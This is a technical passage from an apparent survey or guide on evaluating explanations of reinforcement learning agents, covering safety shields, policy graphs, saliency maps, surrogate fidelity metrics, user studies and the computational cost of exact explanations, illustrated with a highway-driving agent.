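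xSRL may be more useful to developers than it was to these readers. Shefin and colleagues used the graph to find states with high $Q_{\text{risk}}$, then forced the basic agent to take harmful actions there. Forcing these actions half the time lowered the agent's safety score by about 72%. This shows that mistakes in those states can greatly reduce safety, although the agent might never make them on its own. A comparison with forced mistakes in randomly chosen states would show how much the graph contributed.

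They then protected the agent without retraining it, by having a safety policy replace the agent's action whenever $Q_{\text{risk}}$ exceeded a threshold. This made the agent much safer under the same attack. But the explanation and the protection both depend on the critic, so if the critic misses a danger, the graph won't show it and the safety policy won't replace the agent's action.

### Whether a safe action was available

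Shields answer this question using a model of the environment. A shield is a filter that blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. It measures risk as the chance of a violation within $h$ steps if the agent takes the safest possible actions afterwards:

$$\text{risk}(s,h) = \min_{\pi}\, P_{\pi}(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps} \mid s)$$

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\ \text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

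Unlike $Q_{\text{risk}}$, this number doesn't depend on the agent's policy. With the parked car ahead, the risk of staying in lane would be close to zero, which shows that the highway agent could have avoided the crash.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses these risks to sort states into four types.

| State | Definition | What the shield allows |
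|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ | Every action |
| Critical | Some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it | Only the actions within it |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds the threshold, but no violation has occurred yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | The violation has already occurred | Nothing |

An accident investigator could use these types to find the decisive mistake. They would trace the recording back from the crash, through the dangerous states, to the last critical one, where the agent still had a safe action. If the agent took a risky action there, that was probably the mistake. If it took a safe one and still ended up in danger, it may have been unlucky.

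Shields are usually huge lookup tables, so the researchers explain them with decision trees at three levels. The first tree sorts states into the four types. The second gives the actions that the shield allows in one group of critical or dangerous states. The third shows what could happen after a blocked action, even if the agent then takes the safest action at every step. In their example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and the second allows only braking because the distance is below 5 metres. The third shows that if the car keeps its speed for one more step, braking after that won't prevent a collision.

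The researchers tested the method on highways with two or three lanes, where the car had either a fixed or a variable speed. The table compares the number of entries in the shield with the number of nodes in the trees.

| Highway | Shield | Shield as a single tree | First-level tree | Second-level trees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
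| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Most of the reduction in size comes from using a tree instead of a table. On the largest highway, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and the hierarchy makes the part that people read first another ten times smaller. A tree of 57 nodes still has 29 leaves, and one of the second-level trees for two lanes had 81 nodes. The trees also require someone to write useful predicates by hand, such as whether the car has enough distance to brake. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports no user study testing whether people understand the trees.

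The method needs an accurate model of the environment. On the largest highway, the shield allowed no risk, yet the car crashed a few times during training because the model was slightly wrong. The trees reproduce the shield exactly, including any such errors. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns its model from data rather than relying on one built by hand. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk critic, so an evaluator would have to test that critic instead.

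The risk threshold also applies to single actions, not to a whole drive. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the highway agent passes 100 junctions. At each junction, it takes an action with a 1% chance of a crash, although a harmless action is available. The shield allows all of these actions, but the chance of at least one crash over the drive is 63%. An earlier design, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), compares each action with the safest one available but doesn't limit the total risk either.

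*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when some risk is acceptable, no shield can both enforce the overall limit and allow every safe policy. In the paper's example, the limit on the probability of failure is 50%, and the agent reaches one of two states with equal probability. Each state has one action that leads to certain failure. An agent that takes the fatal action in only one of the states stays within the limit, while an agent that takes it in both always fails. The shield has to allow or block the action without information about what the agent would have done in the other state. Heck and colleagues also built shields that guarantee the limit, but these block some safe policies.

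The biggest limitation for an evaluator is that the trees explain the shield, not the learned policy. They show which actions are too risky, but not which of the remaining actions the agent tends to choose. The trained highway agent and its untrained copy would have the same trees. To learn about the agent, testers could run it in the simulator with the shield off and count how often it chooses a forbidden action in each group of states.

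*Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) chooses tests by using a model to rank states by how much the agent's decision in each one affects safety. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, this ranking would pick out the parked car, as long as the model includes parked cars.

Testers can also compare the agent's risk with the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. In *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a policy for maintaining a network of bridges had a 3.5% chance of a safety violation, while the best possible policy had none, so all of that risk was avoidable. Gross also found that the policy gave too much weight to the first bridge, which gives developers a place to start investigating. The model used invented rates of deterioration, so the figures don't apply to real bridges.

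### Comparing neuron activity in different situations

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, looked inside the network for differences between situations. They first use a model checker to find the states that the agent can reach and that are relevant to a chosen safety property. They then run the network on these states and calculate how strongly the activations of each pair of neurons correlate:

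$$W_{ij} = \text{Corr}(A_i, A_j)$$

Here $A_i$ is the list of neuron $i$'s activations over all the states in the set. Each node in the resulting graph is a neuron, including the input neurons, and each connection is weighted by the correlation between its two neurons. PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages, gives a high score to neurons that correlate strongly with other high-scoring neurons. Another algorithm divides the neurons into communities whose members are closely connected. Gross and Spieker build one graph for each set of states and compare the graphs.

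The main experiment used a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. It compared 12 states relevant to finishing one job with 206 relevant to finishing two. The top-ranked neuron was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two. The most important inputs for one job were the fuel level, the passenger's destination along one axis, and the number of jobs completed. For two jobs, they were the destination and the number of jobs completed.

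To check these rankings, Gross and Spieker disconnected the important inputs and ran the model checker again. The probability of finishing one job fell from 1 to 0, and the probability of finishing two fell from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi were choosing at random among four destinations. This confirms the network needs those inputs. But almost any taxi agent would fail without the destination, and they don't report disconnecting low-ranked inputs for comparison.

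A second experiment divided the 206 states into 22 critical ones, where the agent's highest and lowest Q-values differed by at least 100, and 184 others. Unlike the shield's definition of "critical", this one depends on the agent's own estimates. The top neuron was in the fourth layer for critical states and in the third for the rest. The input indicating whether the passenger was on board was among the top inputs only for the critical states.

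These differences are weak evidence that the network handles safety in a special way. With only 12 states, two unrelated neurons would typically show a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative, by chance. The neuron communities also overlapped by 97% in the first comparison and 93% in the second. In a cleaning-robot task, Gross and Spieker compared running out of energy with switching rooms wrongly. The communities overlapped by 95% and the ranking of inputs was identical, so an evaluator could hardly use the analysis to tell the two failures apart.

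For the highway agent, it would be more useful to compare states that lead to a collision with similar states that don't. Testers could collect both sets in the simulator, since the neuron analysis doesn't need a model checker. They would then have to change the neurons or inputs that differ between the two sets and see whether the collision rate changes.

### Tracing a decision to earlier mistakes

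An agent may avoid a dangerous action because it once tried that action and was penalised. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) tested this explanation on an agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent drives a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. It uses a table of Q-values instead of a neural network. The researchers logged every update to the table and marked a step as a bad experience if it involved a collision, leaving the road, failing to yield or a lesser hazard.

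They then replayed the log in three ways. The first replay kept everything and reproduced the trained agent exactly. The second skipped the bad experiences, and the third kept them but removed their penalties. On the full task, the trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, and the agents from the other two replays never did. Bad experiences made up about 22% of the updates in this stage, so part of the difference may come from changing so much of the log. The researchers didn't test removing the same number of ordinary updates.

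In an earlier training stage with only a pedestrian, the trained agent reached the goal 34 times out of 40, compared with 32 when the replay skipped the bad experiences and 10 when it removed only their penalties. Without the penalties, the agent still learned that the dangerous actions moved it forward, and nothing discouraged it from repeating them. However, the three versions did about equally well in three of the six training stages.

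Irfan and colleagues also explained single decisions. They looked at the last moments before one of the altered versions failed and chose a state where the trained agent would have acted differently. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the trained agent's choice if the experiences or their penalties were removed. For 46 of 47 decisions, they found a group whose removal, or loss of penalties, made the agent choose the failing version's action. In 25 cases, the group contained only one experience.

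In one case, the trained agent preferred to brake and steer left rather than accelerate straight ahead. During training episode 435, it had accelerated straight ahead in the same state and gone off the road. With that experience in the log, braking and steering left had a Q-value 6.14 higher than accelerating straight ahead. Without it, accelerating straight ahead had the higher Q-value, by 1.49. When the replay kept the experience but removed its penalty, braking and steering left led by only 0.48, so most of the agent's preference for it in this state came from the penalty.

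An evaluator could check such an explanation against the log, which is rarely possible with a reason that a language model infers from recordings. But many of the agent's choices were close to ties, so a small change could reverse them. Bad experiences also weren't always the only cause, since removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed. The trained agent also rarely reached the explained states by itself. When Irfan and colleagues gave it control in those states in nine failing drives, it recovered in three, and in the other six the car was already too close to leaving the road. Without the relevant bad experiences, the agent recovered in none of the nine.

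The replay is exact only for agents that use a table, where each update changes a single entry. In the highway agent's network, each update changes weights that affect many states, and all later updates depend on the result. Researchers would need to estimate the influence of each experience and test those estimates separately. The developer should still keep the training log. If even a simple search of the log finds no parked cars, the evaluator has a likely reason why the agent doesn't avoid them and a situation to test before the car goes on the road.

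## Checking an explanation against the agent and with its readers

Irfan and colleagues could check their explanations by replaying the training log, but explanations of a neural network need other checks. Evaluators need to test separately whether an explanation predicts the agent's actions, whether it names their actual causes, and whether it helps people judge the agent, because an explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. A surrogate might predict nearly all of the highway agent's lane changes but attribute them to the wrong cause. An explanation that names the right cause might still leave its readers unable to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one.

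### Predicting the agent's actions

The simplest measure is action agreement, the share of test states in which the surrogate $\hat{\pi}$ chooses the same action as the agent $\pi$:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Suppose testers compare a surrogate with the highway agent in 1,000 states, 25 of which are dangerous, meaning a wrong action would probably cause a crash. The surrogate and the agent disagree in 20 states, 15 of which are dangerous.

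| States | Number | Same action | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| All others | 975 | 970 | 99.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |

A developer could truthfully report 98% for a surrogate that is wrong more often than right where it matters. One remedy is to give each state a weight $w(s)$ that reflects its risk:

$$A_w = \frac{\sum_i w(s_i)\,\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\right]}{\sum_i w(s_i)}$$

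Agreement falls to 87% if a dangerous state counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, and to 57% if it counts a hundred times as much. Because these figures depend on the chosen weight, it is safer to report the 40% as well. The weights should come from simulated crashes or a model of the environment rather than the agent's own Q-values, which would give little weight to the parked car because the agent doesn't recognise it as a danger.

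Twenty-five states are also too few for a precise estimate. The true agreement in dangerous states could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%, and testers would need roughly 370 such states to estimate it to within five percentage points. They should also separate the two kinds of mistake. If the surrogate keeps its lane where the agent swerves into an occupied one, the evaluator misses a fault. If the surrogate swerves where the agent keeps its lane, the evaluator gets a false alarm, which a quick test on the agent would expose.

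High agreement may just mean that the agent is easy to predict. If the highway agent keeps its lane in 90% of states, a surrogate that always predicts "keep lane" scores 90%. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) imitated agents that play Atari games. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded play, so a surrogate that always predicted that action would agree with it perfectly. Shefin and colleagues measured how often xSRL's graph identified which of an agent's two policies was in control. Their best result, 94.7%, was for an agent whose task policy made most of the decisions. Evaluators should therefore report the surrogate's score alongside the score from always guessing the most common answer.

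Another measure is the difference in return when the surrogate drives instead of the agent. Saulières lists a version of it by Rosenfeld:

$$D = J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi})$$

Here $J$ is the average return over many episodes. This measure can catch a rare mistake that has large consequences but hardly affects agreement. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar gap outside reinforcement learning. Simple surrogates closely imitated networks that predict numbers but lost the extra accuracy that had made the networks worth using. In several cases the surrogates predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

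A small $D$ is not enough either, because a cautious driver and an aggressive one can earn the same return. Driving better than the agent does not make a surrogate more faithful. If the highway agent crashes once in 1,000 episodes and its surrogate never does, the surrogate fails to reproduce the fault that the evaluator wants to find. Testers should compare collision costs as well as returns, and count a difference in either direction as an error.

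### Running an agent built from a policy graph

Evaluators can test a policy graph in the same way by turning it into an agent. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, did this for CartPole. They recorded each trained network for 2,000 runs and described the states with ten predicates, such as "pole falling left". They then built an agent that finds its current node in the graph and takes the action the network most often took there.

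The first version often dropped the pole or ran off the track. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to exploit a state the predicates couldn't describe, in which the pole leans but stays steady because the cart is moving. Adding two predicates solved the problem. The inventors of this kind of graph had checked its explanations against sentences written by experts, a check that might never have exposed the missing predicates.

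Climent and colleagues then tested the improved graphs on 105 networks, 15 for each of seven training lengths. They also ran mixed agents that chose randomly between two sources of actions at every step.

| Source of each action | Runs in which the pole stayed up for all 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Network | 78.65% |
| Graph | 78.16% |
| Network or graph | 72.95% |
| Network or a random action | 5.54% |
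| Random action | 0% |

Replacing half of the network's actions with random ones ruined its performance, while replacing them with the graph's actions lowered it by less than six points. The graph's actions are therefore mostly compatible with the network's, but not necessarily the same. When both agents faced the same starting conditions, the correlation between how far each moved the cart was only 0.26, and for the movement of the pole it was 0.55. Climent and colleagues concluded that the graph roughly describes the agent's general strategy but may not explain individual runs precisely.

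The overall success rates are also nearly equal because differences between the graphs and the networks cancel out. For networks trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the graphs kept the pole up in more than 80% of runs and the networks in fewer, so the graphs must have done worse than the networks trained for longer. The graphs also had a cluster of failures between steps 25 and 50 of a run, which the researchers attribute to trouble recovering when the pole was far from upright. Someone who used the graph to predict when the network fails would therefore expect failures at the wrong times.

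*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) extends the test to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. The researchers built graphs from 1,500 episodes in each of five kitchens and made two agents from each graph. The greedy agent always takes the most common action in its node, and the stochastic agent takes each action as often as the original did. In two kitchens, the greedy agents consistently outscored the originals. In another, the greedy agents stopped working properly, while the stochastic agents did almost as well as the originals.

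The researchers recommend the stochastic graphs, and the case for them is even stronger in safety work. Suppose the highway agent moves left in 2% of the states in the "boxed in" node, where the left lane is occupied. The greedy graph never moves left there, so it omits the behaviour that causes crashes.

The Overcooked predicates allow about 37 million combinations, so the rebuilt agents sometimes reached states missing from the graph. When this happened, the agents used a state from the graph that differed in one predicate or, if there was none, acted at random. Part of their score therefore reflects these fallbacks, and an evaluator should count how many steps relied on them. The researchers also calculated the probability each graph assigned to the original agent's recorded moves. The graphs with the fewest predicates gave the highest probabilities, because a coarser description leaves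 fewer outcomes to predict. These probabilities therefore can't fairly compare graphs with different predicates.

### Testing the causes that an explanation names

None of these measures can show which of two inputs caused an action if the inputs always change together. Suppose every slow lorry in the recordings is also close. A surrogate that moves left because the gap is short will match, in every recorded state, an agent that moves left because the lorry is slow. To tell them apart, testers have to create scenes with a slow lorry far away or a fast one nearby.

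*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) applied this reasoning to saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. Researchers make these maps by calculating how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or by blurring small areas or masking objects and measuring how the output changes. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims that earlier papers had based on such maps. Forty of the claims were explanations of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

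They tested three claims of their own on agents trained to play two Atari games. Blurring part of an image creates a scene the game could never show, and the network's response to it may not reflect normal play. They therefore used Toybox, a version of the games that lets researchers change the game itself, so that every altered image is a scene the game could produce.

The best-known claim concerned Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and the saliency map lights up around the tunnel. This suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, in which case the map should light up around the tunnel wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways and, in another test, mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The bright area did not reliably follow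 the tunnel, so the brightness in the original scene depended on the tunnel's position.

In saliency maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent may have used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the score stayed about as salient as before. The drop in reward confirmed that the score mattered, as the maps had indicated, but the maps showed almost nothing about how the agent used the score or when that use would lead to failure.

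The last claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. The researchers based this on their impression from watching the game. Across 1,000 recorded frames, saliency and distance were at most weakly related, positively for some enemies and negatively for others. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, even this weak relationship disappeared.

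These experiments show that a saliency map can't support a claim about what an agent has learned without a further test. They covered two games and one training algorithm, so they don't establish that every map misleads. Atrey and colleagues recommended using the maps to suggest hypotheses. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that is still their main use, and the field has mostly produced new kinds of map or agents with built-in attention.

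Some later studies measure the maps more systematically. One from 2021, described in the same paper, found that the salient areas of Atari agents gradually came to resemble where people look as the agents played better, though this is only a correlation. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a separate network to draw the maps and reports more faithful results than five other methods across six environments. Such scores measure how well a map picks out influential pixels. Concluding from those pixels that the agent aims at tunnels still requires an experiment like the one in Breakout.

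The highway agent receives 25 numbers instead of an image, which makes such experiments easier. Testers can change only the lorry's speed in 200 scenes, count how often the agent's choice changes, and then do the same for an input the explanation ranks as unimportant and compare the two counts. They also need to avoid what Atrey and colleagues call "fat-hand" interventions, which change something else that matters. For instance, moving a car forward to close one gap opens another behind it.

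Researchers also use less direct tests. Saulières describes one by Wäldchen and colleagues, who showed a Connect Four player only the squares that an explanation marked as important and counted how often it won. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes another, in which researchers train an agent further using the steps that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much it improves. An improvement shows that the steps were useful for training, but the agent may have acted as it did for some other reason.

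### Testing readers with questions that have right answers

An accurate explanation can still fail its readers. Ratings of satisfaction, understanding or trust don't reliably reveal this, because people may give high marks to an explanation that is merely convincing. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that heavy reliance on human judgement can reward persuasiveness, and limits its own benchmark to automatic measures. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes questions that researchers can mark as right or wrong:

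| Question for the reader | Source of the right answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do next? | The agent's action | Readers may guess it easily, and one action reveals little about a long drive |
| What is the agent's overall goal? | The reward used in training | Researchers have to train several agents with different rewards |
| What is it trying to do over the next few steps? | Labels written by researchers | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
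| What change would make it act differently? | The agent's action in the changed state | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computing |

A safety evaluator should also ask readers which of two agents is safer and check their answers against the agents' measured collision rates, because this question is closest to the decision the evaluator has to make. The time readers take to answer is another objective measure, though a noisy one.

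Next-action questions need particular care when the explanation is a surrogate. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, gave participants a readable policy and asked them to work out what the agent would do. One of the paper's trees begins by checking whether "feature 12" is at most 14,173.283, and a person could follow it to the correct leaf without learning anything about the game. Researchers should also mark answers against the agent's action, not the surrogate's, because someone who followed the highway surrogate perfectly would still be wrong about the agent in 15 of the 25 dangerous states.

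Qian and Zhao also showed people clips of the original agent and the surrogate and asked them to rate their trust in each. Such ratings are informative only if researchers compare them with how trustworthy each agent is.

A better test is to have readers apply the explanation to a new case. In one part of *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a search-and-rescue map with a failed task and an explanation of which conditions had not been met, then predicted what would happen on a second map. Every participant tried both the new explanations and an older kind, and the researchers measured correct answers separately from ratings. Participants answered more questions correctly with the new explanations, probably because these distinguished conditions that always held from those that held only sometimes.

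### What happened when researchers compared four methods

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. Each question showed a scene from the game with an explanation, and the participant chose one of the four goals, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

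| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People's ratings of the explanations did not reliably reflect how well they identified the goal. They felt they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but identified the goal about half as often with the descriptions. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although their accuracy with them was second highest. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only about 24% of those were right.

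The agent trained to lose a life is the closest in this study to an unsafe agent. Even with the videos, participants recognised its goal in only 45 of 100 answers, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive. Accuracy was higher with the reward forecasts, at 50.5%, but mainly because this was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy with the forecasts was close to chance. Researchers should check their questions for such shortcuts before recruiting participants.

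The study had no group that saw the scenes without an explanation, so it can't show how much any explanation added. Some participants found the task confusing, and there were only four questions per method. The question also favours explanations of the future over saliency maps, which cover only one action. Three of the four methods, including the best, came from Towers's own earlier work, although one of the three did little better than chance. Still, Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, in which people also did poorly while feeling confident. The readers of SySLLM's summaries who became more confident without becoming more accurate fit the same pattern.

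Comparisons like this are uncommon. In a survey published in October 2026, Saulières counted 238 papers directly about explaining reinforcement learning. Only 55 (23%) compared their method's explanations with those of another method, and the same number included a user study. The survey covers papers only up to 2024, so it misses the most recent studies. An earlier survey by Milani and colleagues found user studies in 16 of 74 papers, about the same share. So for most published methods, evaluators will have to run their own tests with readers. Rachum and colleagues recommend user studies with objective measures of success for comparing methods that produce different kinds of output, such as a graph and a written summary.

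For the highway agent, an evaluator could prepare pairs of agents with known collision rates and ask safety engineers which of each pair is safer. Some of the more dangerous agents should drive smoothly in ordinary traffic, so that the engineers can't succeed by choosing the one that looks better. One group would see recorded drives and the explanation, and another would spend the same time on recorded drives alone. If each engineer judged one pair, the study would need about 80 engineers per group for a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% correct. That many are hard to recruit, so each would judge several pairs. The evaluator should also record each engineer's confidence and count separately how often they approve a dangerous agent and how often they reject a safe one.

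## Measuring how an explanation method scales with network size

A method that passes these tests on the small highway agent may still fail on the large one, which has 100 times as many parameters. Researchers often describe a method as scalable without saying what grew. It could be any of four quantities:

- The number of parameters in the network.
- The size of the input or state space, meaning how many numbers the agent observes and how many situations it can meet.
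- The hours that people spend writing predicates, labelling examples or inspecting neurons.
- The length of the explanation.

These can grow separately. The two highway agents differ only in parameters. Letting the small agent observe ten vehicles instead of five would double its inputs but add less than 10% to its parameters. A different quantity tends to limit each family of methods:

| Method | Usual limit | What changes with 100 times the parameters |
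|---|---|---|
| Clips, written summaries, behaviour measures | State space, because recordings cover so little of it | Each network run costs more |
| Policy graphs, trees, rules | Length, and hours spent writing predicates | Each run costs more, and a more complicated policy needs a longer description |
| Scores for each input, such as SHAP | Number of inputs | Each run costs more |
| Exact proofs about the network | Parameters and inputs together | The proof may become impossible in practice |
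| Probes | Hours spent labelling examples | Each probe has more activations to fit |
| Reverse-engineering | Hours spent inspecting the network | People have many more parts to inspect |

These entries follow from how the methods work, not from an experiment that compared them.

### Counting network runs for the highway agent

Scoring the highway agent's inputs takes the least computation when the evaluator changes one input at a time. The evaluator runs the network once on the original observation and once for each of the 25 changes, 26 runs in total. But this method can miss the importance of inputs that substitute for each other. Suppose two cars are in the left lane, and either one is enough to keep the agent from moving left. Removing only one car doesn't change the agent's decision, so both cars score zero.

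Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, avoid this by testing each input in combination with every possible set of the others. Let $v(S)$ be the network's probability of moving left when only the inputs in $S$ keep their real values and the rest take typical ones. With $n$ inputs in the full set $N$, the score of input $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

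If the probability of moving left is 0.9 with neither car present and 0.1 with one or both, each car now scores −0.4, the average of a 0.8 drop when it is added first and no change when it is added second.

The exact calculation needs a run for every subset of the inputs, which for 25 inputs is $2^{25}$, or 33,554,432 runs. Treating each vehicle's five numbers as a single input reduces this to $2^5 = 32$, but the scores then can't show whether the lorry's speed or its distance mattered.

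In a dense network, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, a run takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Each run of the large agent therefore takes about 100 times as many operations as a run of the small agent. The table gives rough times for explaining one decision on a processor that performs a trillion operations per second.

| Calculation | Network runs | Small agent | Large agent |
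|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a time | 26 | 5 microseconds | 0.5 milliseconds |
| Exact Shapley values, five vehicles | 32 | 6 microseconds | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Exact Shapley values, 25 inputs | 33,554,432 | 7 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Exact Shapley values, 50 inputs | About $10^{15}$ | Over 7 years | Over 700 years |

Adding parameters increases the computation per run but not the number of runs, while doubling the inputs from 25 to 50 multiplies the number of runs by 33 million. A developer who tests a scoring method on larger networks with the same 25 inputs has therefore not tested how it scales with the number of inputs, which is most likely to limit it.

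At 11 minutes per decision, explaining 1,000 decisions by the large agent would take about eight days, and averaging over 100 sets of typical values would increase that to about two years. Tools usually sample only some of the subsets, which makes the computing time manageable but means the scores are estimates. Evaluators should therefore repeat the calculation to see how much the scores vary.

### Questions that are hard to answer exactly

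Some questions about an agent are hard to answer exactly, whatever method the evaluator uses. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how hard four such questions are for decision trees, linear models and neural networks. The models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. For the highway agent, an input might be whether a car is alongside on the left, and the answer might be whether the agent moves left.

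| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to alter the answer? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs guarantee the answer, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer? | NP-complete | Easy | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
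| With these inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give a "yes"? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means that an algorithm can always find the answer in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size (polynomial time). No such algorithm exists for the other entries unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The $\Sigma_2^p$-complete entry is probably harder still, because researchers doubt it would have a polynomial-time algorithm even if they could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

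The first question shows why trees are easier. A program can go through the leaves that give a different answer, count how many of each leaf's conditions the current observation fails, and take the smallest count. A network has no such list, and in the worst case no known method does much better than trying a huge number of combinations.

Despite these results, converting a network into a tree may not remove the difficulty. The time is polynomial in the size of the tree, but a tree that copies a large network accurately may be enormous. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees an answer is also hard for trees, so even in a model that people can read, a short reason for an answer may be hard to find.

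Making the network shallower does not remove the difficulty, because the hardness results already hold for networks with only a few layers. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) later showed that finding a small sufficient set of inputs is hard even with a single hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues used a finer measure of difficulty and found a gap between shallow and deep networks on the first question, for example between 6 layers and 36, but their proof relies on an unproved assumption about complexity classes.

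Worst-case hardness rules out an efficient algorithm that works for every possible network, but a particular trained network may be much easier. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs. If the highway agent had 25 yes-or-no inputs, an evaluator could run it on all 33,554,432 combinations, store the results in a table, and use the table to answer all four questions. The large network would only make the table take about 100 times longer to build. But the real agent's inputs are continuous, so no table can list them all.

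The hardness results also apply to exact answers, and an approximate answer may be enough. For the counting question, 10,000 random settings would give the share of "yes" answers to within about one percentage point. But if the agent moves into an occupied lane in only one setting out of 100,000, a sample of that size will probably miss it, just as random test episodes miss rare crashes. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always estimate a neural network's count to within a small percentage of its true value.

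### Exact explanations of small agents

In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) looked for exact explanations for trained agents. Each explanation is a set of inputs that, if held at their recorded values, guarantees that the agent takes the same actions throughout a run of several steps. A simple way to find one is to start with every input and try dropping them one at a time. Each time, a verifier checks whether any values of the dropped inputs could change an action. If they could, the last input dropped goes back in.

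A set of inputs is minimal if no input can be dropped from it, although a different set may be smaller. Finding a minimal set for a single decision by the highway agent takes only 25 checks. Finding the smallest set can take exponentially many checks, and each check is itself an NP-complete problem.

One task used a 10×10 grid with obstacles, and the other used a wheeled robot called TurtleBot. Each network had two hidden layers, with 8 units per layer for the grid (about 180 parameters) and 32 per layer for the robot (about 1,500 parameters). The researchers compared several ways of finding the smallest set, with a three-hour limit for each step in the run. The average times below cover only the runs that finished.

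| Search for the smallest set | Grid: solved | Grid: average time | Robot: solved | Robot: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large query covering all steps | 29.8% | 405 s | 27.1% | 2,228 s |
| Collect the small changes that alter an action, working backwards through the run, then find the smallest set that blocks them all | 99.7% | 39 s | 96.8% | 267 s |

A better algorithm solved the problem in nearly every run, although the problem is hard in the worst case, and it kept the explanations short. On the grid, the smallest sets averaged 7 inputs, compared with 35 when the researchers explained each step separately and combined the results. But the small highway agent has nearly 70 times as many parameters as the robot's network, and the time for a check can grow exponentially, so these results give no reason to expect exact explanations of the large agent.

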